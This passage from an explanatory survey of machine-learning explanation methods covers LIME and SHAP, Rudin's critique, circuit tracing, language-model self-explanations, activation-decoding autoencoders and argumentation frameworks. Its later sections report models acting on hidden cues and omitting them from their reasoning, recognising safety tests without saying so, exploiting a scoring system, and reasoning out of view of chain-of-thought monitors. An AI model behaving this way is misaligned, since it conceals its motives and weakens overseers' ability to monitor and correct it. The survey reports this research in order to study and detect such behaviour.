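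Random sampling also makes the scores vary. Suppose a program gives all copies equal weight and draws 20 of them: five with both symptoms, seven with A only, four with B only and four with neither. Such a draw is not unusual, but it gives scores of 9.6 for A and 10.1 for B, which puts the less important symptom at the top of the list. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, and they drew 15,000 copies in their tests. More copies help, but a text of a hundred words has more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible copies, so any sample covers only a tiny fraction of them.

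Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, trained random forests on German credit records and on weather measurements, then displayed the forests' own rules beside LIME scores and two versions of SHAP. On both datasets, the rules and the scores conflicted in places. Some of the conflict arises because the displays measure different things, since a range of values can appear in many rules and still have little effect on the prediction. They judged agreement by eye and computed no overall figure. They treat a conflict as a reason to investigate, which seems right, because the two-symptom example shows that methods can disagree even when none has failed. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, argues that no single technique suits all data and all users.

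Some disagreement is less innocent, since Kathirgamanathan and colleagues note that people can build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that was always right would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may rely on different features.

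Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS seemed to depend on age in a way the simple model could not capture, so race might have appeared to matter only because the approximation was poor. This dispute could not have arisen if COMPAS had been a published, readable model.

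Rudin also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules using age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

For tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records or blood tests, this argument is hard to answer. It is weaker for images and text. Even MedicalPatchNet, the chest X-ray model from the previous section, is readable only at the level of its patches, and no readable model comes close to the performance of a large language model. Auditors and patients also often have no say in which model an organisation uses, but they still need to examine it.

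An imperfect surrogate can still reveal a real fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, accuracy dropped to 57.3%. A developer who sees the same odd words in several explanations can test whether the classifier relies on them, so one wrong explanation matters little. But a defendant or loan applicant has only one case and needs the explanation of that case to be right.

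### Replacement models for language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the surrogate idea to the inside of language models. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The artificial neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic team kept the attention layers and replaced the MLPs with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Only a small fraction of the transcoder's units are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the need to name a sport. The team calls these units "features", though they are patterns inside the model, not inputs to it.

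As with LIME, the training balances accuracy against simplicity. It minimises the gap between the substitute's outputs and those of the MLPs, plus a penalty for active units. The team built substitutes for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For the small model, the best substitute chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 50% of tests. These tests excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The average error in reconstructing the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

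To study a single prompt, the researchers build a second version of the substitute model. They fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed and add a correction wherever the substitute was wrong. This version matches the original exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the corrections make up for everything the transcoder missed. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

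To get that evidence, the team changed units and observed how the original model responded. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the diagram of active units shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the units for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last column. However, suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to itself would have given 92. In a broader test, the diagrams' estimates of how strongly one unit influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

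The diagrams have two gaps. First, the corrections appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are unexplained, and for one deliberately garbled prompt they made up almost all of the diagram. Second, the diagrams do not explain the attention patterns. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the diagram traced the answer to a unit marking B as correct but did not show how the model had identified the right year.

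The choice of substitute model also affects the explanation. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps in a diagram from the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in one from separate transcoders for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter paths may leave out steps that the original model takes.

These explanations are for specialists, since a trimmed diagram often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers label and group the units by hand. They make mistakes even in arithmetic, where they can check every case. The team at first mistook a unit that detects "6 + 9" for one that represents any sum ending in 5. More specialists can now make these diagrams because researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published replications and tools through Neuronpedia.

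Fidelity varies widely in work from 2026. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Its prompts all concerned an AI agent's memory, whereas Anthropic had used varied text and removed the easy tokens, so the difference between this 98.7% and Anthropic's 50% does not measure progress. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 without corrections. The resulting images kept the originals' composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

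A dispute similar to Rudin's has begun over whether researchers need a second model at all. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable, so researchers can study the network itself instead of an approximation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Both findings can be true, because each neuron may be readable even if one prediction involves far too many for anyone to read.

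Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also shifted from breaking models down completely into understandable parts towards work with nearer-term uses, such as monitoring models for problems that do not appear in their written reasoning.

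## Explanations in words: how they are produced and whether they match the model

Almost anyone can follow a sentence such as "The predicted risk is high because the patient has symptom A," which takes less effort than reading a surrogate model's formula, tree or diagram. A program can produce that sentence in at least five ways. It can copy a phrase from the patient's notes, imitate explanations that people have written, put a feature score into words, prompt a language model to explain its own output, or translate a network's internal activity into text. The results look alike but differ greatly in how closely they are connected to what the model computed.

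### Passages copied from the input

In this field, a rationale is a passage that a program copies from the input to justify a prediction. For example, it might copy "trouble swallowing since March" from a set of medical notes. The simplest method scores every word, as in the coloured-text displays described earlier, and prints the highest-scoring phrase, so any fault in the scores carries over to the rationale.

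Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a stricter version in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained two networks together on beer reviews. One selected words from the review, and the other predicted the rating from those words alone. Training penalised long or scattered selections, which favoured short, readable phrases.

This design guarantees that the predicting network receives only the rationale. But the selecting network still processes the whole review, and nobody can see why it chose those words. In principle, it could select a comma whenever the review is favourable and a full stop whenever it is not, and the predicting network would learn to predict ratings from punctuation. The reader would then see the predicting network's entire input but still not know why the rating was high.

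### Sentences learned from people's explanations

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a network to write sentences about photographs of birds. The network receives the image and a classifier's predicted species, and it learns from human-written descriptions of such photographs. A sentence about a yellow belly could fit dozens of species, so the training also rewards sentences that identify the right one. The network therefore learns to mention distinguishing details, such as a red eye or a hooked bill. The training does not test whether the classifier responded to those details.

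Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to language in *e-SNLI*, a collection of human-written explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If a man is playing guitar on stage in one sentence and asleep in the other, a person might write that nobody can play guitar while asleep. Some of their models gave the label together with an explanation. Others wrote the explanation first, and a separate network predicted the label from that text alone. In the second design, the label depends on the explanation, but it is still unknown why the first network wrote that explanation.

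Explanations learned this way tend to be plausible, because the model is trained to produce what a person would write, but this training doesn't make them faithful. A person labels the guitar pair a contradiction because of what "asleep" means. A network may have learned only that words about sleeping usually signal a contradiction in its training data, yet it could give the same explanation as the person.

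### Feature scores turned into sentences

Feature scores are a firmer basis for an explanation in words, because a program calculates them from the model's own outputs. However, each score measures something specific, and sentences tend to leave out what that is. For the patient with both symptoms in the earlier example, "A added 16 points to the risk" and "A added 10 points to the risk" are both correct, because the two scores measure different things.

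| Question | Points for A | A sentence that includes the question |
|---|---|---|
| How far would this patient's risk fall without A? | 16 | "Without symptom A, the predicted risk would be 4% instead of 20%." |
| What is A's share of the rise from 1% to 20%, averaged over both orders of adding the symptoms? | 10 | "Of the 19-point rise, A's average share is 10 points." |
| How much would A raise the risk of someone with neither symptom? | 4 | "On its own, symptom A would raise the predicted risk from 1% to 5%." |

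A reader told that "A added 10 points" would probably expect the risk to be 10% without A, but the model would give 4%. Rago and colleagues avoided this problem by writing text only for occlusion scores, because they did not think they could honestly describe a SHAP average in a simple sentence.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, translated SHAP scores anyway. They trained random forests on two datasets, one for predicting whether a customer will leave a telephone company and one for predicting from body measurements whether a person smokes. Each forest used five features. A fixed procedure then produced the text:

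1. It computes the SHAP score of each feature for one person.
2. It separates the features that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.
3. It describes each numerical feature as above or below average.
4. It states the prediction, gives the supporting features in order of importance, and adds the opposing ones as a caveat.

The researchers corrected the grammar with a commercial program. A result might read: "The model predicts that this person smokes because their haemoglobin is above average, although their weight is also above average."

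This template avoids the objection by leaving out the numbers. Readers can't misinterpret "10 points" if the sentence omits it, but they also don't learn how far the prediction would move. The phrase "Because their haemoglobin is above average" could still mislead them by suggesting that more haemoglobin always points towards smoking, when a random forest may respond only to a narrow range of values. Rossberg and colleagues asked participants how clear the sentences were and which they preferred, so their user test did not show whether readers drew correct conclusions about the forest. Rago and colleagues seem right on the narrower point that a SHAP number needs its comparison stated beside it, and that the sentence is then no longer simple.

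An auditor can check a template's wording once and know what it will produce for any set of scores. A language model writes more fluently and can adapt to the reader, but it may add a cause that the scores do not support. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which one level is responsible for fidelity to the model and a later one uses a language model to make the explanation accessible. Somebody still has to compare the final text with the scores, because the language model rewrites the explanation after the fidelity step.

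In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) have the language model produce the scores as well. They grouped data from 71 fitness-tracker wearers into two clusters, which they labelled positive and negative well-being. They trained a classifier to reproduce the grouping, explained it with standard methods such as LIME, and put examples of those explanations into the prompts of two language models, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. For a new case, the language model returned a feature ranking and a plain explanation in a single reply.

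The language model's feature rankings had a high correlation (0.92) with those from the standard methods, but this measures agreement with other explanations, which are themselves approximations. If similar features matter for most people in the data, a language model could score well by repeating the usual ranking from its examples. It would then be least reliable for unusual people, who arguably need an explanation most.

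### Do a language model's own reasons help to predict it?

When a language model explains its own answer, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. A chain of thought is written before the answer, and the model processes those steps as it continues, so they can affect the answer. But they may have no effect, because the model may have computed the answer internally before writing them.

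The most favourable recent evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. For example, one question describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease. After the model answers and explains its answer, the researchers find another case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Five other language models then predict how the first model will answer that case, once without its explanation and once with it.

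The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the proportion of correct predictions. If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they would gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, an NSG of 30%. A negative score means the explanations made prediction worse.

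Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped the predictors. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results were similar when the predictors read the model's chain of thought instead of its explanation for users. Larger Qwen 3 models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

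The researchers also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had answered the question in the same way. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence in the study that the model's explanations are more than sensible comments on the case, which another capable model could also supply. They appear to contain some information about the particular model that wrote them.

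Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading the explanation. The figure was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

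When the task was to predict a person's income, changing the person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, and changing their occupation made one about 1.25 times as likely. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. This overall pattern doesn't suggest that the explanations hide a bias, although the previous example does. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

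These results are about prediction, which is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues compare a self-explanation to the simple models that LIME fits. Suppose a lending model rejects people because of their postcode, but its explanation gives low income as the reason. Where postcode and income are correlated, a reader who believes the explanation will usually predict the next decision correctly. Comparing applicants who differ only in postcode would expose the false reason. Pairs that differ in at most two features can do this, but only for features that the dataset records.

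*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared chains of thought with justifications written after the answer. It used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Judges saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation. Both kinds of explanation helped human participants and language-model judges. The language-model judges gained no more from chains of thought than from justifications. A weaker judge improved by 30.2 percentage points on average with chains of thought and 31.5 with justifications, and a stronger one by 14.9 and 15.6.

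The size of those gains is somewhat uncertain. The language-model judges could decline to guess, and on one type of question the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected by chance. Part of its improvement may come from guessing more often. The gains also depended on how Hong and Roth varied the questions, for example by replacing a key term or adding a relevant fact.

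### Planted cues and edited reasons

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by asking a model the same question with and without a cue in the prompt. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, the model always gave one. The researchers then added a line of code to the background instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. This is a clear omission, but a milder failure than giving a false reason, because an answer of just "42" contains no reason. The behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

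In earlier experiments, models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the answer options in a prompt's sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose "A" when it was wrong, but their chains of thought justified the choice on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

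Tests with planted cues can prove that an explanation left out something that mattered, but not that it is faithful, since a model might mention the cue and misstate everything else. Mayne and colleagues also object that these tests find something only while the cue still influences the model. As models get better at ignoring misleading cues, the tests detect less, and a good result may just mean that the cue no longer works. The odd-number experiment shows that some cues still influenced models in 2026.

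Researchers can also edit the reasons stated in a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. The effect varied widely by task. The edits often changed the answer on algebra word problems, so the model was using what it had written. They seldom did so on easy science questions, presumably because the model could reach the answer without writing anything down.

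More capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Problems that required a written chain of thought in 2023 may no longer require one, so results from older editing tests probably overstate how much current models depend on their written steps.

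### Text generated from internal activity

A model's written reasons can leave things out, so researchers also study its internal activity. A language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. The activation encodes information that later layers use. People can't interpret the raw numbers, so researchers train a second model to describe them.

*LatentQA* trains a decoder, itself a language model, to answer open-ended questions about a model's activations. The training needs activations with known contents. Researchers can obtain these by instructing a model to behave in a certain way, then train the decoder to answer questions about that behaviour. But the question can give the answer away. A decoder asked whether the model inferred that the user spoke Russian may answer yes without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained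 decoders of this kind and found that rewording a question could shift the decoders' scores by 10%.

Their natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions or known answers. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, using fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the original list of numbers.
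3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a less technical account of the method, gives the reason for this roundabout arrangement: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. The researchers instead measure the fraction of variance explained:

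$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared reconstruction error}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score can be high even if the description is unreadable or false. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on ordinary summaries of text. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

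False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often make claims about the text the model was reading, and those are easy to check. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors occurred at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

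Claims about the model's own processing are harder to check, so the researchers looked for other evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description already referred to a rabbit before the model wrote the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor convert both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output, but much remains unexplained because the edit failed in the other half of cases.

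They did the same in the odd-number experiment, where the descriptions mentioned the reward that the model's reply had left out. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made the model much more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked. This result is more convincing than the one from the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the new answer.

Researchers have also used the method to find a fault that they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language, well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

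Another use of these descriptions is to detect whether a model has recognised a safety test without saying so in writing. The researchers examined 50 tokens from each transcript. In ten of 16 tests, the descriptions indicated recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing tests. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions indicated recognition less often than the model's own writing did. Even tokens right next to a written suspicion did not produce a matching description.

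The descriptions also depend on which layer they come from. The researchers examined a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network referred to this motive, while those from a later layer mentioned only specific habits that resulted from it. Each description covers one activation at one point, so a reader still has to work out how it contributed to the answer. A patient or loan applicant could not reasonably do that, and even specialists use the text to form hypotheses that they then test by other means.

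Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use the method in future pre-release audits to check whether a model recognises tests without writing that it does. Lindsey thinks the concern that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

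## Explanations built as arguments for and against a prediction

Most text explanations give only the reasons for a prediction. An argument-based explanation also gives the reasons against it and a rule for combining the two. A reader who rejects one reason can therefore work out whether the prediction would still follow without it.

### Which arguments survive an attack

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard theory in 1995. In a Dung framework, each argument is a point in a diagram, whatever its content, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), the attacks alone determine which positions are logically consistent.

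Suppose a program warns a doctor about a patient, and there are three arguments to consider:

- A: The patient has difficulty swallowing, so her risk of cancer is high.
- B: A throat infection explains the difficulty swallowing.
- C: The test for a throat infection was negative.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. In Dung's theory, a set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and some member attacks each outside argument that attacks the set. The set {A} is not acceptable because A does not attack B, and {B} is not acceptable because B does not attack C. The set {C} is acceptable because nothing attacks C. The set {A, C} is also acceptable because C attacks B. It is the largest acceptable set, so the warning stands.

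If the laboratory then admits that it mixed up the samples, this admission becomes a fourth argument, D, which attacks C. The largest acceptable set is now {B, D}, so the warning is no longer accepted, even though all the earlier arguments remain.

Some debates have no single winner. If two diagnoses rule each other out, each attacks the other, so either is acceptable alone but not both together. Dung defined several ways to choose in such cases, and the most cautious is to accept neither.

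Dung's frameworks are too limited for most predictions. They contain only attacks between arguments, but a symptom can support a diagnosis. They also accept or reject each argument outright, while a model such as QCancer gives a percentage. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) describes extended frameworks with support alone, with both attack and support, and with three kinds of relation.

### Weighing arguments with numbers

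In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, arguments can attack or support each other, and each has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

One common rule is DF-QuAD, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. It first combines the supporters, with strengths s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on, into one number and the attackers, with strengths a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on, into another:

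$$v_s = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i) \qquad v_a = 1 - \prod_j (1 - a_j)$$

If there are no supporters or no attackers, the corresponding number is 0. The difference between the two numbers then moves the claim up or down from its base score v<sub>0</sub>:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s \end{cases}$$

For example, the claim "this patient is at high risk" might have a base score of 0.5, two supporting arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacking argument of strength 0.3. The combined support is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 and the attack is 0.3, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

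A reader who disagrees with one of the reasons can change it and repeat the calculation.

| Reader's change | Combined support | Combined attack | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Remove the supporter of strength 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Remove the supporter of strength 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Remove the attacker | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Raise the attacker to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

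If a strength above 0.5 counts as "high risk", only the last change reverses the decision, so the reader learns that the conclusion does not depend on either supporter alone. The reader can also add an argument. For example, an objection of strength 0.5 to the attacker reduces the attacker's strength from 0.3 to 0.15 and raises the claim's strength to 0.825.

The importance of each argument depends on the scoring method, as it does for the features in a bar chart. Removing the arguments one at a time gives effects of 0.15, 0.10 and −0.15, while their Shapley values are 0.225, 0.175 and −0.15. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) defines removal, gradient and Shapley scores for arguments, which have different properties. Such scores are needed only for large graphs, since a reader can inspect all of a small one.

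Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's score, and strengthening one on the opposing side never raises it. But the change may have no effect. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, points out that if one supporter and one attacker both have a strength of 1, the claim stays at its base score whatever the other arguments are. A reader could then contest every other argument without changing the result. Other rules, such as the quadratic energy model, avoid this.

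### Reading a neural network as a debate

Potyka also showed that certain neural networks already are argument graphs. These are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through successive layers without looping back. Each neuron becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. A neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs, determines the base score β. The strength of argument i is then

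$$s_i = \varphi\Bigl(\ln\frac{\beta_i}{1-\beta_i} + \sum_j w_{ji}\, s_j\Bigr), \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where w<sub>ji</sub> is the weight of the connection from j to i. For example, a neuron with a bias of 0 has a base score of 0.5. If it has a supporter of strength 0.6 with weight 2 and an attacker of strength 0.3 with weight −1, the sum is 0.9 and its strength is 0.71. This is the same calculation that the neuron performs, so the graph is the model itself, and its faithfulness is not in doubt.

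Potyka concedes that these networks remain hard to understand because they are so large and dense. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 connections between them. The arguments between input and output also have no content that a person can assess, so a doctor could not dispute "neuron 37 attacks neuron 112" on medical grounds, as they could "difficulty swallowing supports high risk".

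The base scores are also questionable. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, note that a base score should express how strong an argument is before the debate, but a network's settings start as random numbers. Training then adjusts them all together to make the output accurate, so the resulting base score is fitted without anyone judging how plausible the argument is.

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) addresses the problem of size by merging neurons in the same layer that produce similar outputs, then translating the smaller network into an argument graph. Like the surrogates described earlier, this graph approximates the original model, but it keeps the layers. To check faithfulness as well as fidelity, Ayoobi and colleagues also compare the merged neurons with the ones they replace. They found their graphs more faithful than LIME's explanations, though faithfulness fell as the graphs became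 smaller.

Kim and Lee modified the method to compress one layer at a time, so that each step can correct for errors in the previous one. They tested it on breast cancer records, using a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The error in the outputs fell by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104. The mismatch between merged and original neurons fell only from 0.4342 to 0.4084, so it is much easier to preserve the network's outputs than the internal arguments that lead to them.

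Compression may also leave too much to read. Kim and Lee measure complexity by multiplying the number of merged neurons in each hidden layer, which gives the number of routes through those layers. With five merged neurons per layer, two layers have 25 routes, which a reader could follow, but twenty layers have about 95 trillion.

*On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the compressed graph identifies the same important arguments and links as the original. Compression preserved the argument scores fairly well on four datasets, including diabetes and cancer records. The correlation with the original scores was mostly above 0.85, and at moderate compression roughly 70% of the ten highest-scoring arguments stayed in the top ten.

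The scores for links did much worse. In many tests, only about 30% of the top ten links stayed the same, sometimes even when the researchers had removed only a fifth of the neurons. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because they had to estimate the link scores. They also used tiny networks for this test, with no more than ten neurons per layer. Still, links are what an argument graph adds to a list of feature scores. A reader of a compressed graph can have some confidence in which arguments are influential, but much less in which attacks and supports make them influential.

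### Arguments written by agents and language models

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) set up a debate between two software agents about an image classifier's output. Each agent argues for a particular class, using visual features from inside the classifier as its arguments. The agents learn which features to choose, and each adds what it learns from the other to its own private argument graph.

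The agents may disagree about what an argument implies. In one illustration, the first agent recommends a pizzeria and the second objects that the pizza has pineapple on it. The first agent likes pineapple, so it counts this as another reason to go. Similarly, one agent could treat an image patch as evidence for a class while the other treats the same patch as evidence against it.

These debates only approximate the classifier, because the agents work through a surrogate of it. They also add turn-taking that was not part of how the classifier made its prediction. Kori and colleagues report that the debates were more faithful to the classifiers than conventional methods were. They also measured consensus and persuasion rate, which describe how the agents affect each other. These measures do not show whether a person would understand the classifier better or would be right to be persuaded.

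Freedman and colleagues' argumentative language models get readable arguments more directly, by asking a language model to write them. To decide whether a claim is true, their system takes these steps:

1. It prompts the model for one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. In a deeper version, it also requests a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments, which makes seven arguments in total, including the claim.
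3. It asks the model how likely each argument is to be valid, and uses the answers as base scores.
4. It applies DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

A user can then contest the result. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and when the user lowered its score to 0.5, the answer changed to "true". With a chain of thought, a user can object in a new prompt, but there is no guarantee that this will have the intended effect.

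Freedman and colleagues describe these explanations as faithful because the arguments and scores fully determine the answer. This is correct for the last step, where the graph produces the final answer. But the language model wrote the arguments and chose the scores, and the graph does not explain how. For example, the user could see that the model had given the fallacious argument a score of 0.9, but not why. The graph also does not explain the answer that the same model would have given without it; it is a separate justification for that answer.

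Much of the decision can also come from the claim's base score, which the arguments don't show. In another example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain had a supporter scored 0.85 and an attacker scored 0.70, and it ended at 0.75. With a neutral base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give only 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.7, so the model was already fairly confident and the two arguments barely affected the result.

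The accuracy tests suggest that the method relies heavily on this initial confidence. On true-or-false claims from medical exam questions, GPT-4o (2024) was right 85% of the time with a chain of thought and 83% of the time with one argument on each side. When the researchers set the claim's base score to 0.5, so that only the arguments determined the answer, accuracy fell to 74%. Most of the other models also did worse with a neutral base score. Users therefore have to choose between a more accurate system that relies partly on an unexplained number and a less accurate one that decides only from arguments they can see.

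Generated arguments can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. One fluent argument for a prediction and one against it can make a settled question look evenly disputed, even though presenting both sides seems fair. A model can also overrate an argument it wrote itself, as the score of 0.9 for the fallacious argument shows.

### Explaining by contrast

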